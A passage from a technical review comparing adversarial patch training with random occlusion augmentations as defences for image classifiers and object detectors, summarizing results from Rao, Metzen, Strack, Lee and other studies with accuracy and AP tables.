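Each search uses most of its 25 steps to turn noise into a working patch, and the next search starts from noise again. This is wasteful because one training step changes the model's weights only slightly, so a patch that was close to the most damaging one before the step probably still is afterwards. An image-specific patch is of limited use for the next image, but a universal patch can be kept and improved as training continues.

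In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) trained models against small changes to the whole image, keeping a single shared perturbation throughout training and updating it once per batch. With a = 1 and K = 1, this takes twice as much computation as ordinary training. A second version removes most of the remaining overhead by computing the gradients for the weights and the perturbation in the same backward pass.

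On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with the two-pass version was 91.8% accurate under universal perturbations optimized against it, compared with 9.2% for an ordinary classifier. Accuracy on clean images fell from 95.2% to 93.5%.

The idea worked much worse with patches. Metzen and colleagues trained a network against one shared, constantly updated 24 × 24 patch on 64 × 64 images. The network was 41% accurate under new universal patches whose optimization started from random noise, but only 9% accurate when it started from a piece of a photograph. The network had learned to resist little beyond the kind of patch used in training.

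Their own method, meta adversarial training, keeps 1,000 patches. Each starts as a shrunken training photograph and has its own target class and step size, so that they do not all converge on the same weakness. For each training image, the method does the following:

1. Draw five stored patches at random and use forward passes to find the one that gives the highest loss.
2. Improve a copy of that patch, ξ, with five gradient steps on the current image.
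3. Train the network on the image with the improved patch and the correct label.
4. Move the stored patch Ξ a quarter of the way towards the improved one: Ξ ← 0.75 Ξ + 0.25 ξ.

The table gives accuracy under the most damaging universal patch that Metzen and colleagues found. They ran up to 2,500 steps per attack, with several starting points and many step sizes.

| Training on Tiny ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
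|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 2% |
| New patch for each image, five steps from noise | 57% | 6% |
| One shared patch, one step per batch | 49% | 9% |
| 1,000 stored patches, one step per image | 58% | 45% |
| 1,000 stored patches, five steps per image | 59% | 53% |

The second row shows the risk of saving money just by cutting the number of steps. Five steps from noise produce weak patches, and a network trained on them has almost no protection. Starting from a good stored patch, five steps took about an hour longer over the whole two-day run and gave 53%, and even one step gave 45%. All these results are against universal patches, not the harder image-specific ones.

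### Making the patches in advance

Optimizing a few patches before training and pasting them into the training images as an ordinary augmentation takes even less computation, because the training run then involves no search. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested this with YOLOv10, a fast object detector, in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. They optimized a patch that hides people, trained a detector with the patch pasted on a quarter of the people in the training images, optimized a new patch against that detector, and repeated the cycle up to five times.

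Bayer and colleagues warn that if too large a share of the people in the training images carry a patch, the detector can learn to treat the patch as part of a person and report people who are not there.

In the simplest version, each detector trained only on the latest patch. Plain grey squares on people lowered the AP from 0.59 to 0.52, and optimized patches lowered it by another 0.10 on average. All the trained detectors resisted the first patch better than the original detector did, but patches from later rounds did much more damage on average. With three new patches per round, each detector did worse against the previous round's patches than its predecessor had. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set prevented this forgetting.

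Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to harden a detector efficiently. However, they tested saved patches, so their results are weaker evidence about training that updates its patches at every step. Using saved patches also reduces computation less than it appears to, because each new round requires training the detector for another 100 passes through the data.

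### Several objects in one image

Detectors raise the cost further if the search handles each object separately. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, count the passes that the classifier methods would then need. For Rao and colleagues' method, the count is

> n × K × (1 + t)

where n is the number of objects and t is the number of positions tested per step. A street scene with seven people, 25 steps and four positions would take 875 passes for one image. This is a pessimistic count, since a single backward pass can give the gradients for all seven patches at once.

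PBCAT, the method Li and colleagues propose, puts a patch near the centre of each object's box, divides it into 64 small squares, and keeps the half with the largest gradients. It also adds a faint perturbation to the whole image. Each batch goes through the network eight times in a row, and every backward pass updates the weights, the patches and the perturbation together. To compensate, PBCAT makes one-eighth as many passes through the dataset, so the total computation stays about the same as in ordinary training.

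Li and colleagues report that adversarial patch training took 44 hours on eight GPUs for Faster R-CNN, a common detector, against 34 hours for a form of Lp adversarial training. They give no time for ordinary training. They also started from a feature-extracting network already adversarially trained on ImageNet, and the 44 hours exclude that earlier training.

PBCAT also needs more than its quickly computed patches to make a detector robust. Against a hiding patch optimized for each detector, the undefended Faster R-CNN had an AP of 0.373, and training with the patches alone did not improve it (0.354). Adding the whole-image perturbation raised the AP to 0.728, and also choosing the squares by gradient raised it to 0.776. Choosing the squares at random gave 0.590. PBCAT lets its patches change each pixel by at most a quarter of the full range, so the patches may have been too weak to improve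 robustness much by themselves.

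## How much protection does random occlusion give an image classifier?

Random occlusion gives an image classifier little or no protection against patches optimized for the trained network. The most direct evidence comes from Rao and colleagues, who trained the same network on random patches and on optimized ones, then ran the same long white-box attacks on both. Later tests on faces, road signs and handwritten digits are less thorough but mostly agree, and the evidence on ImageNet is only indirect.

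### Random and optimized patches compared

The network was ResNet-20, a small classifier with 20 layers. Rao and colleagues trained it from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of photographs of 43 kinds of road sign. All images were 32 × 32 pixels. On each dataset they trained one network in each of these ways:

- ordinary training, without patches
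- random occlusion, with patches of random pixel values at random positions
- adversarial patch training with the patch always in the same place, near the top left corner
- adversarial patch training at random positions
- adversarial patch training with a position search that tests one move per step
- adversarial patch training with a position search that tests four moves per step

Each optimized patch took 25 steps to make. The attacker's patches were 8 × 8 pixels and stayed off the central 10 × 10 pixels. Rao and colleagues found that patches used in training also had to avoid the centre, because random patches there caused a large drop in accuracy.

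The attacks on the finished networks were much longer than the searches in training. They ran three searches of 1,000 steps and 30 searches of 100 steps on each image, all from different random starts. The table gives results for the attack that tests four moves per step, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,273 road signs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean error | CIFAR-10, robust test error | GTSRB, clean error | GTSRB, robust test error |
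|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.7% | 100.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% |
| Random occlusion | 9.1% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 79.9% |
| Adversarial, fixed position | 10.1% | 85.1% | 2.1% | 93.9% |
| Adversarial, random positions | 9.1% | 63.3% | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial, one move per step | 8.7% | 62.8% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| Adversarial, four moves per step | 8.8% | 45.1% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

On CIFAR-10, random occlusion gave almost no protection. After the attack, the network trained with it classified 1 image in 1,000 correctly, compared with none for the ordinary network and 549 in 1,000 for the best adversarially trained one.

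Random occlusion helped on road signs, but it gave less than a quarter of the benefit of adversarial patch training at random positions. Under attack, the network trained with random occlusion still classified about 256 of the 1,273 signs correctly, compared with about 15 for the ordinary network and about 1,064 for the network trained on adversarial patches.

Clean accuracy is no reason to prefer random occlusion over adversarial training. Random occlusion lowered the clean error slightly on both datasets, but most of the adversarially trained networks did about as well as the ordinarily trained network or better. Each method was trained only once, so differences of less than a percentage point mean little.

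Rao and colleagues also tested universal patches. Against patches aimed at one target class, the best adversarially trained network had an error of 9.1%, barely above its 8.8% error on clean images. They did not report this test for the network trained with random occlusion, so the two training methods can be compared only on image-specific patches.

### How the result depends on the length of the attack

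An attack with few steps per search would have made random occlusion look like a good defence. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, Rao and colleagues varied the number of steps, with three attempts per image and random positions that did not move.

| Steps per search | Ordinary | Random occlusion | Adversarial, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.9% | 54.7% | 16.4% |
| 25 | 98.9% | 76.1% | 16.7% |
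| 50 | 99.7% | 86.6% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 93.8% | 18.1% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 95.1% | 37.9% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 57.2% |

Random occlusion seems to lower the robust test error by 42 percentage points when the patch attack runs for 10 steps, but the benefit is only 2.5 points when it runs for 1,000. The training made successful patches harder to find, but they still existed for nearly every image.

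Longer searches also expose weaknesses in adversarial patch training. Its error hardly changed between 10 and 100 steps, and a tester who stopped there could easily have concluded that more steps would make no difference. The error then tripled between 100 and 1,000 steps. It was still rising steeply at the end of the table, so an even longer attack would probably raise the 63.3% and 45.1% in the main results, whereas the 99.9% for random occlusion can hardly go higher.

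Whether many short searches or a few long ones worked better depended on how the network was trained. Thirty searches of 100 steps and three searches of 1,000 both take 3,000 steps in total. The short searches worked slightly better against the network trained with random occlusion, causing an error of 99.4% compared with 97.5%, but the long searches worked much better against the network trained on adversarial patches, causing an error of 57.2% compared with 33.0%. This may be because the occlusion-trained network has so many weaknesses that an attacker who starts again soon finds one, while an attacker of the adversarially trained network has to refine each patch for longer. A fair test needs both kinds of search, so Rao and colleagues combined them.

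Rao and colleagues mapped where patches ended up in 1,000 searches of 10 steps each, and the maps fit this reading. Patches could cause errors from nearly any allowed position in both the ordinary network and the one trained with random occlusion. They had to move to particular places to cause errors in the adversarially trained networks, and none of the 1,000 searches succeeded against the network trained with four moves per step.

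### Position and content on road signs

On GTSRB, random occlusion gave more protection than adversarial patch training with a fixed patch position, with a robust test error of 79.9% compared with 93.9%. Rao and colleagues suggest that the position of the training patches may matter more than their content.

The likely cause is the position of the fixed patch. Even against the ordinary network, optimized patches in that position caused errors on only 12.5% of road signs, while patches that could start anywhere and move caused errors on 98.8%. A sign usually fills the middle of its photograph, so the patch near the corner may mostly have covered background. The network therefore trained on few patches that caused errors, and on none in other positions. On CIFAR-10, where a patch in the same position caused the ordinary network to misclassify 99.9% of images, fixed-position training gave more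 protection than random occlusion.

Comparing networks that differ in only one respect is more informative. The following figures are reductions in robust test error, in percentage points, relative to ordinary training.

| Training patches | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Random content, random positions | 0.1 | 18.9 |
| Optimized content, fixed position | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| Optimized content, random positions | 36.7 | 82.4 |

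On both datasets, the benefit of the combination was much larger than the sum of the other two. Varying the positions helps a lot when the content is optimized, and it takes no extra computation. Rao and colleagues' suggestion holds for fixed patches on road signs, but random content is not a substitute for optimized content. With random positions in both cases, optimizing the content cut the error on road signs from 79.9% to 16.4%.

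### More pixel steps or a position search

In the main comparison, the methods that search for patch positions used more computation than the others. Rao and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison in which every method used 50 forward passes per training patch. This allows 50 pixel steps without moves, 25 steps with one move tested per step, or 10 steps with four moves tested per step.

| Training with 50 forward passes per patch | CIFAR-10, robust test error | GTSRB, robust test error |
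|---|---|---|
| 50 steps, no moves | 35.7% | 20.0% |
| 25 steps, one move per step | 62.8% | 10.4% |
| 10 steps, four moves per step | 56.5% | 23.2% |

On CIFAR-10, extra pixel steps were the better use of the budget, and going from 25 to 50 steps at random positions reduced the error from 63.3% to 35.7%. On GTSRB, the same change raised the error slightly, from 16.4% to 20.0%, and testing one move per step worked best.

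The budgets are less equal than they look because they leave out backward passes. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, the three methods use 150, 100 and 70 units of computation per patch, so the method that did best on CIFAR-10 also used the most computation of the three. But it also beat the 25-step method with four moves per step, which uses 175 units and had an error of 45.1%. The CIFAR-10 results therefore still favor more pixel steps when backward passes are counted.

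The 10-step result is the most useful for a defender choosing between random and optimized patches. Training with patches optimized for only 10 steps gave an error of 56.5% on CIFAR-10 and 23.2% on GTSRB, compared with 99.9% and 79.9% for random occlusion. Ten steps may not be enough elsewhere, since Metzen and colleagues got almost no protection on Tiny ImageNet from patches optimized for five steps, starting from noise.

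### How far the comparison can be generalized

The experiment was fair to random occlusion in one respect, because the network trained on images whose covered regions followed the same restriction on position as the attacker's patches. A defender outside the laboratory would not know where a patch would appear. The comparison is still narrow, because it uses only small images, one small architecture and random pixel values as filling. Cutout's flat squares, CutMix's pieces of other images and Patch Gaussian's partial noise might give different results.

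Adversarial patch training also has limits when the attack changes. In *Robustness Out of the Box*, Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) used Rao and colleagues' code to train VGG16 on road signs and on PASCAL3D+, a set of photographs of objects such as cars and aeroplanes. They then ran two attacks that work only by sending images to the network and using its outputs. Texture PatchAttack picks pieces from a prepared collection of textures and learns where to put them. Sparse-RS randomly changes positions and pixel values and keeps the changes that help the attack. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified images that each attack caused the network to misclassify.

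| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial patch training |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL3D+, one textured patch | 91.6% | 34.2% |
| PASCAL3D+, four textured patches | 95.4% | 79.5% |
| PASCAL3D+, Sparse-RS, one patch | 99.6% | 75.4% |
| GTSRB, one textured patch | 90.1% | 79.9% |
| GTSRB, Sparse-RS, one patch | 92.6% | 79.4% |

On PASCAL3D+, the patches could cover up to 10% of the image in total. Splitting that area into four patches more than doubled the attack's success against the adversarially trained network, probably because the training used single patches.

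Cosgrove and colleagues' GTSRB results are much worse than those of Rao and colleagues, even though the patches covered at most 1% of the image instead of 6.25%. Resolution may be part of the reason. Cosgrove and colleagues enlarged the signs to 224 × 224 pixels, so 1% of the image is about 500 pixels, while the 8 × 8 patch used by Rao and colleagues has 64. The attacks by Cosgrove and colleagues may also have been able to cover the symbol in the middle of the sign, which Rao and colleagues did not allow.

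These tests did not include random occlusion, so they do not change the ranking of the two methods. They do show that a low robust test error under one attack may not hold under another. Cosgrove and colleagues got better results from a different kind of network, designed to detect and ignore occluders. The Sparse-RS attack succeeded against it on only 18.0% of PASCAL3D+ images. But on road signs that network was only 61.7% accurate without any attack, because it confused similar signs.

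### Later tests on faces, signs and digits

*RADAP* (2023), a defence for face recognition, is the closest thing to a second direct comparison, this time with Cutout. Its tests used MobileFaceNet, a small network, to recognize 100 people in 112 × 112 pixel photographs. The attacks took 100 steps to optimize patches shaped like glasses, stickers, a respirator mask or random rectangles. The comparison also included DOA, Wu and colleagues' adversarial training method, which optimizes a rectangle in each training image.

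| Training | Clean accuracy | Glasses | Stickers | Respirator | Random rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.1% |
| Cutout | 93.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 13.9% |
| Cutout with varied shapes | 94.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 17.2% |
| DOA | 80.1% | 3.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 30.8% |

Cutout raised clean accuracy by 3.5 percentage points but did not protect against the patches. Of the variations in the shape of the covered region, only random rectangles helped, and only slightly. The attack could change each pixel by at most 30% of the full range, so a patch that could use any colours would be at least as damaging.

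DOA did better than Cutout on every shape, but it still failed on most images, and its clean accuracy was much lower. The comparison therefore does not show that adversarial patch training succeeds in general. DOA did particularly poorly on glasses and respirators, possibly because it trains on rectangles and these have other outlines.

The most recent white-box test gives mixed results. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained two classifiers on GTSRB, each once with blank squares on the training images and once without. Their method resembles Cutout, but it blanks out squares from a fixed grid in every training image, usually two per image, and chooses squares near the centre more often. They then optimized a patch covering 2.4% of the image for each of 2,000 test images, at one random position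 and for 100 steps.

| Classifier | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 32 × 32 images | Ordinary | 97.9% | 76.1% |
| Small network, 32 × 32 images | Blank squares | 97.3% | 70.0% |
| ResNet-50, 128 × 128 images | Ordinary | 99.2% | 76.6% |
| ResNet-50, 128 × 128 images | Blank squares | 97.9% | 80.7% |

The blank squares made the small network less robust and ResNet-50 more robust. Both differences are larger than the sampling error for 2,000 images, but Saxena and colleagues trained each classifier only once, so variation between training runs could explain part of either difference.

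The attack was also fairly weak. It left the ordinary classifiers about 76% accurate, while even the smaller attack budgets in Rao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment fooled the ordinary network on nearly every image. The attack was weaker partly because its patches were smaller and partly because it made only one attempt at one position. A four-point gain under such an attack is weak evidence of protection.

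McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, searched patch positions much more thoroughly. They trained classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes), with a randomly placed blank square in every image. For each test image, they chose a target from the classes the network ranked least likely and tried to optimize a patch at every possible position, with up to 150 steps at each.

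| Patch size on 28 × 28 images | MNIST, attack success | Fashion MNIST, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 19% | 27% |
| 5 × 5 | not given | 50% |
| 6 × 6 | 45% | 60% |
| 8 × 8 | 80% | not given |

A 6 × 6 patch covers less than 5% of the image. On the MNIST images where a patch worked, it worked at an average of 41 of the 529 possible positions, so an attacker would not have to place it in one exact spot. An attacker who accepted any wrong label would succeed at least as often. The MNIST figures come from 100 images and have a sampling error of several percentage points, but they clearly rule out strong protection.

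McCoyd and colleagues trained their classifier with blank squares to prepare it for a defence that covers parts of the image at test time. They expected the protection to come from that defence. They did not attack a network trained without the squares, so their results do not show whether the squares helped a little.

### ImageNet-scale evidence

No published white-box test, including work from 2025 and 2026, appears to isolate the effect of Cutout, random erasing, CutMix or Patch Gaussian on ImageNet classifiers. For example, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) tests patches at a dense grid of positions on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, but it uses the ten ready-made patches from Pintor and colleagues' dataset instead of optimizing new ones for each network.

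Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) ran the closest white-box test in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* They compared ResNets with vision transformers, which divide an image into tiles and use a mechanism called attention to weigh the information from each. To make the comparison fair, they trained all the networks with the recipe of DeiT, a well-known vision transformer. According to *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021), the original DeiT recipe includes random erasing and CutMix.

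Gu and colleagues optimized 16 × 16 pixel patches, each covering about 0.5% of a 224 × 224 image, for 10,000 steps. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that were misclassified after a patch was added.

| Network | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.6% | 59.3% | 87.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 39.4% | 73.8% | 96.1% |
| DeiT-small | 61.5% | 95.4% | 100% |
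| DeiT-tiny | 63.3% | 95.8% | 100% |

With four optimized patches, covering about 2% of the image, both transformers failed on essentially every image, and ResNet-50 failed on most. Ordinary damage such as blur or noise to the same number of squares hardly affected any of the networks. Even with 32 damaged squares, ResNet-50 made errors on only 3.7% of images. A network trained with random erasing and CutMix can therefore resist natural damage well but optimized patches very poorly.

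These results do not show how much the augmentations helped, because Gu and colleagues did not train the same networks without them. Comparing with networks from other studies would not isolate the effect either, since other training choices also affect how often a network is fooled. In one of Gu and colleagues' side experiments on CIFAR-10, adding a second normalization technique to a ResNet-18 raised the share of fooled images from 51.3% to 71.1%, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

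In the experiment, successful attacks on ResNet-50 needed 455 steps on average, so the 100-step attacks common in other studies would probably have missed many of them. Even a long standard search can miss attacks that work on transformers. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) found that ordinary patch attacks mostly overlook a weakness in the attention mechanism, and that attacks aimed at this weakness fooled every tested vision transformer more often than ordinary attacks did.

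Bai and colleagues did isolate the effect of CutMix on ImageNet, but with a weaker kind of attack. They trained ResNet-50 with different augmentations, including CutMix, RandAugment, which applies random changes of colour and geometry, and MixUp, which blends two whole images and their labels. They then ran Texture PatchAttack, which *PatchAttack* (2020) introduced. This attack does not use the network's gradients, and its four patches could cover up to 10% of the image.

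| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| RandAugment | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| MixUp | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| CutMix and RandAugment | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| CutMix and MixUp | 77.1% | 39.8% |
| All three | 76.4% | 48.6% |

CutMix alone raised accuracy under attack by 29 percentage points without lowering clean accuracy, the best result in these studies for any augmentation that needs little compute. Covering part of the image may not fully explain the gain, because MixUp covers nothing and still gained 12 points. Both methods also mix labels, so the result may not extend to Cutout and random erasing, which do not.

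The gain may also depend on the limits placed on the attack. When Bai and colleagues allowed ten patches instead of four, the accuracy of their best network fell from 52.4% to 34.5%. On CIFAR-10, random occlusion had a 42-point advantage under a 10-step attack, but it almost disappeared when the attack ran for 1,000 steps. CutMix's advantage on ImageNet has not yet been tested against a comparable white-box search.

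## How much protection does it give an object detector?

Researchers have tested random occlusion less thoroughly on object detectors than on image classifiers, and the two most relevant studies had different results. In the first, detectors for infrared images gained almost as much protection from training with random patches as with optimized ones, as long as they also learned to report each patch as an object. In the second, training with occlusion-like augmentation did not make a detector for ordinary photographs harder to fool. Only the second study clearly optimized new patches against the trained detector, which may explain much of the difference.

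### Random patches on infrared images

In an infrared image, brightness shows temperature instead of visible colour. Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, trained YOLOv5, a fast and widely used detector, to find people in such images. Their method, patch-based occlusion-aware detection (POD), changes each training image as follows:

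1. Draw a random number of square patches.
2. Give each patch a random size and position.
3. Fill it with zeros, with random noise, or with the original pixels inverted, so that warm areas look cold and cold areas look warm.
4. Label each patch as an object of a new class, "patch", and train the detector to find both people and patches.

The first three steps amount to random erasing with more varied content. An inverted patch gives (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ (1 − x) in the notation of the patching formula, so the outlines of whatever is underneath remain visible.

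Step 4 goes beyond occlusion, because the detector learns to find the patches as well as to see past them. People matter more than patches, so Strack and colleagues weight the two parts of the classification loss:

> loss = 0.9 × loss for people + 0.1 × loss for patches

They also trained detectors without step 4, which shows the effect of random patches alone. For comparison, they trained another pair of detectors, with and without the patch class, on optimized patches placed in the same random way. These patches came from AdvPatch, an attack that makes one universal patch to hide people. Starting with the fifth pass through the data, the training procedure optimized a new patch against the current detector every 15 passes and added it to a store, from which it drew patches at random.

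All the detectors started from weights trained on colour photographs and then trained on 1,169 infrared images containing 1,810 people. Strack and colleagues tested them with four kinds of patch, all pasted onto the images digitally:

- squares of random noise
- AdvPatch, whose fine texture nobody can currently reproduce for an infrared camera
- HCB, a universal patch that an attacker can make from warming and cooling pastes worn on the body
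- Shape-Loc, the attack from *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches With Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023), which uses a piece of thermal insulation and optimizes its shape and location for each image

The table gives the AP for people, averaged over five repeats.

| Training | No patch | Noise | AdvPatch | HCB | Shape-Loc | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.920 | 0.644 | 0.207 | 0.362 | 0.501 | 1 |
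| Random patches | 0.919 | 0.841 | 0.509 | 0.658 | 0.935 | 1 |
| Random patches and patch class | 0.936 | 0.808 | 0.790 | 0.764 | 0.913 | 1 |
| Optimized patches | 0.926 | 0.874 | 0.813 | 0.788 | 0.935 | 5 |
| Optimized patches and patch class | 0.940 | 0.816 | 0.764 | 0.743 | 0.909 | 5 |

With the patch class, random patches raised the AP under AdvPatch from 0.21 to 0.79. The best detector trained on optimized patches reached 0.81 and took five times as long to train. None of the methods meaningfully reduced accuracy on images without patches. These are by far the best results for random patches in any direct comparison with optimized ones.

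Without the patch class, random patches raised the AP only to 0.51, about half the improvement that optimized patches gave without the class. This is the fairer comparison for Cutout and random erasing, because neither method trains a detector to report the covered regions.

### The same comparison with longer training

*Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, by Strack and colleagues, exists in versions with different results. The version that gives the figures above describes 50 passes through the data and training patches that are also randomly rotated. Another version describes 100 passes and no rotation, and its results are less favourable to random patches alone.

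| Training, 100 passes | No patch | Noise | AdvPatch | HCB | Shape-Loc | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.892 | 0.335 | 0.123 | 0.451 | 0.606 | 21 |
| Random patches | 0.902 | 0.753 | 0.236 | 0.800 | 0.831 | 26 |
| Random patches and patch class | 0.911 | 0.747 | 0.746 | 0.802 | 0.811 | 25 |
| Optimized patches | 0.898 | 0.768 | 0.708 | 0.803 | 0.876 | 106 |
| Optimized patches and patch class | 0.910 | 0.704 | 0.711 | 0.697 | 0.737 | 105 |

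Here, training with random patches without the class raised the AP under AdvPatch only from 0.12 to 0.24, while training with optimized patches raised it to 0.71. Against squares of noise, the same random patches raised the AP from 0.33 to 0.75. The detector had become much better at finding partly covered people, but an optimized pattern could still fool it easily.

With the patch class, the results are similar in both versions (0.79 and 0.75), so the class seems to account for most of POD's success against AdvPatch. The class made little difference under HCB in the longer runs, or under Shape-Loc in either version, where random patches did well without it.

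Training with random patches took about a fifth longer than training without patches, while training with optimized patches took five times as long.

### The content of the random patches

In another experiment, Strack and colleagues kept the patch class and varied the filling. The ordinary detector is in the first row for comparison.

| Content of training patches | Noise | AdvPatch | HCB | Shape-Loc |
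|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patches | 0.644 | 0.207 | 0.362 | 0.501 |
| Blank only | 0.814 | 0.411 | 0.692 | 0.899 |
| Inverted only | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.924 |
| Noise only | 0.819 | 0.775 | 0.729 | 0.926 |
| All three | 0.808 | 0.790 | 0.764 | 0.913 |

Training with blank patches, the closest match to Cutout, gave an AP of only 0.41 under AdvPatch, while inverted pixels and noise each gave about 0.78. Strack and colleagues suspect that blank squares lack the varied texture a detector needs in training.

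The filling mattered far less for the other three attacks. Blank squares worked as well as any other filling against noise and nearly as well against Shape-Loc. Someone who tested only these attacks could conclude that plain Cutout with a patch class was enough.

Mixing all three contents brought no clear benefit over inverted pixels alone. The mix did one point better under AdvPatch and two points worse under HCB, with standard deviations of two to five points over the five repeats.

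### Reasons for caution about the infrared results

The first test set had only 84 images, containing 154 people. Shape-Loc had its own set of 97 images with one person in each. If a detector finds about 80% of 154 people, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way. AP is not a simple proportion, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the gap between the two best methods under AdvPatch (0.79 and 0.81) is too small to rank them. The rise from 0.21 to 0.79 is much too large to be sampling error.

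Infrared attackers also have few patterns to choose from. An HCB patch is a grid of nine cells, each either warm or cold, so at a given size and position it has only 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. Shape-Loc's insulation patches also have only two values, and the attack keeps equal values together so that someone can cut the patch out. A few thousand random patches in training may therefore resemble many of the patches such an attacker could use. An attacker with a printed colour patch can choose thousands of pixel values freely.

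This limit cannot explain the result under AdvPatch, which has fine texture and is not restricted to patterns that are physically possible in infrared. For that result, it matters more whether the patch was a white-box attack on every detector in the table. Strack and colleagues do not state whether they optimized a new patch against each trained detector or reused one patch.

The patches may have been reused across detectors. The paper describes the Shape-Loc patches as 97 individually optimized shapes and locations for 97 images, which suggests that one set served every detector. AdvPatch was also barely more harmful than random noise to the detector trained with random patches and a patch class. The detector's AP was 0.790 under AdvPatch and 0.808 under noise, and the longer runs gave 0.746 and 0.747. A patch made for a different detector would likely produce such small gaps, but they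 could also mean that the detector was robust or that the optimization failed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

If the patches were reused, the table shows resistance to transferred patches, and the AP of 0.79 is not evidence of white-box robustness. The scores for detectors trained on optimized patches would be equally uncertain. Strack and colleagues mark AdvPatch as an attack those detectors had already seen in training, but that label doesn't establish whether the test patch itself was among the stored ones.

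The optimized training was also a weak version of adversarial patch training. It made a new patch every 15 passes, so in a run of 50 passes the detector could train on only three patches for long. When Rao and colleagues trained classifiers, they optimized a patch for every attacked image in every batch. Strack and colleagues think their detectors overfitted to the one attack used in training, especially when the detectors also had to report the patches. In the longer runs, adding the patch class to optimized training lowered the AP from 0.80 to 0.70 under HCB and from 0.88 to 0.74 under Shape-Loc.

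Such overfitting is plausible, because other researchers have seen it with the same approach. Adversarial YOLO (AD-YOLO), which inspired this part of the experiment, adds a patch class and trains the detector on optimized patches. Zheng and colleagues used it to locate patches and blank them out, and found that it worked poorly on two kinds of adversarial clothing pattern missing from its training data. The AP for people was 0.18 with one and 0.08 with the other. Retraining it on a much more varied collection of patches raised these figures to 0.22 and 0.38, which are still low.

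### An attacker who knows about the patch class

POD's success depends heavily on the patch class, so it matters whether the class still works against an attacker who expects it. YOLOv5 gives each candidate box one score for containing any object and separate scores for the classes. POD trains the detector to give patches a high object score, which counteracts attacks that try to lower every object score in the image. But an attacker who knew about the class could leave the patch's own box alone and lower only the scores for people. Strack and colleagues do not report an attack of this kind.

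Tests of AD-YOLO give a rough idea of how POD might perform against an attack designed with the defence in mind. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, whose standard patches targeted the undefended detectors, AD-YOLO raised the average AP for people from 0.31 to 0.63. Li and colleagues rebuilt the method on the detector Faster R-CNN and attacked it with full knowledge of the defence. The AP was 0.390, compared with 0.373 for the undefended detector, so the defence gave almost no benefit. These results show that a patch class can look like a strong defence until the attack takes it into account. They do not establish that POD would fail as badly, because AD-YOLO trains on optimized patches instead of random ones, and the two teams used it in different ways.

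A patch class may also give little protection against appearing attacks, in which the detector reports a patch as an object. POD's tests covered only attempts to hide people. Zheng and colleagues tested patches designed to be detected as people and found that AD-YOLO hardly reduced the false detections, and slightly increased them on several detectors. They explain that AD-YOLO's own detector, which detects both people and patches, misidentified the patches as people.

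### New patches against an augmented detector

In the second study (*IPG*, 2025), Lee, Na and colleagues trained YOLOv5 on the 80 kinds of object in COCO, once in the ordinary way and once with extra augmentation meant to make it robust to common occlusions. The augmentation changed brightness, applied geometric distortions, and replaced dropped-out parts of the image with Gaussian noise. Lee and colleagues then optimized a new set of universal patches against each detector, so this study leaves no doubt about the attack, unlike the first.

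Their name for the attack is incremental patch generation. A standard attack optimizes one patch on all the available images until the loss stops improving, which took 49 hours on one graphics processor. Lee and colleagues instead do the following:

1. Draw a small random set of images, about 550 in the main experiment.
2. Optimize the patch on that set for 200 passes, using smaller and smaller steps, and save the result.
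3. Draw a new set, return to large steps, and continue from the current patch.

This produced 25 patches in 113 hours, or one every four and a half hours. Each patch was somewhat weaker than the one from the standard attack.

The patches had a success rate of 0.600 against the ordinary detector and 0.593 against the augmented one, a difference of less than one percentage point, although the augmentation was meant to help with covered objects.

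These rates need some care, because Lee and colleagues define the attack success rate as

> 1 − (objects the detector finds ÷ all objects in the images)

An object counts as a success for the attacker even if the detector would have missed it without a patch. On clean images, the ordinary detector found 59.6% of the objects, so a patch that had no effect would have a success rate of about 0.40. Subtracting the clean misses gives a better idea of the patches' effect. The last two columns below, calculated from Lee and colleagues' figures, are approximate because the clean and attacked tests may have used different images or confidence thresholds.

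| Detector | Test patches | Success rate | Missed without a patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Optimized for it | 0.600 | 0.404 | 0.196 |
| Occlusion-like augmentation | Optimized for it | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.196 |
| Ordinary | Patches later used in training | 0.621 | 0.404 | 0.217 |
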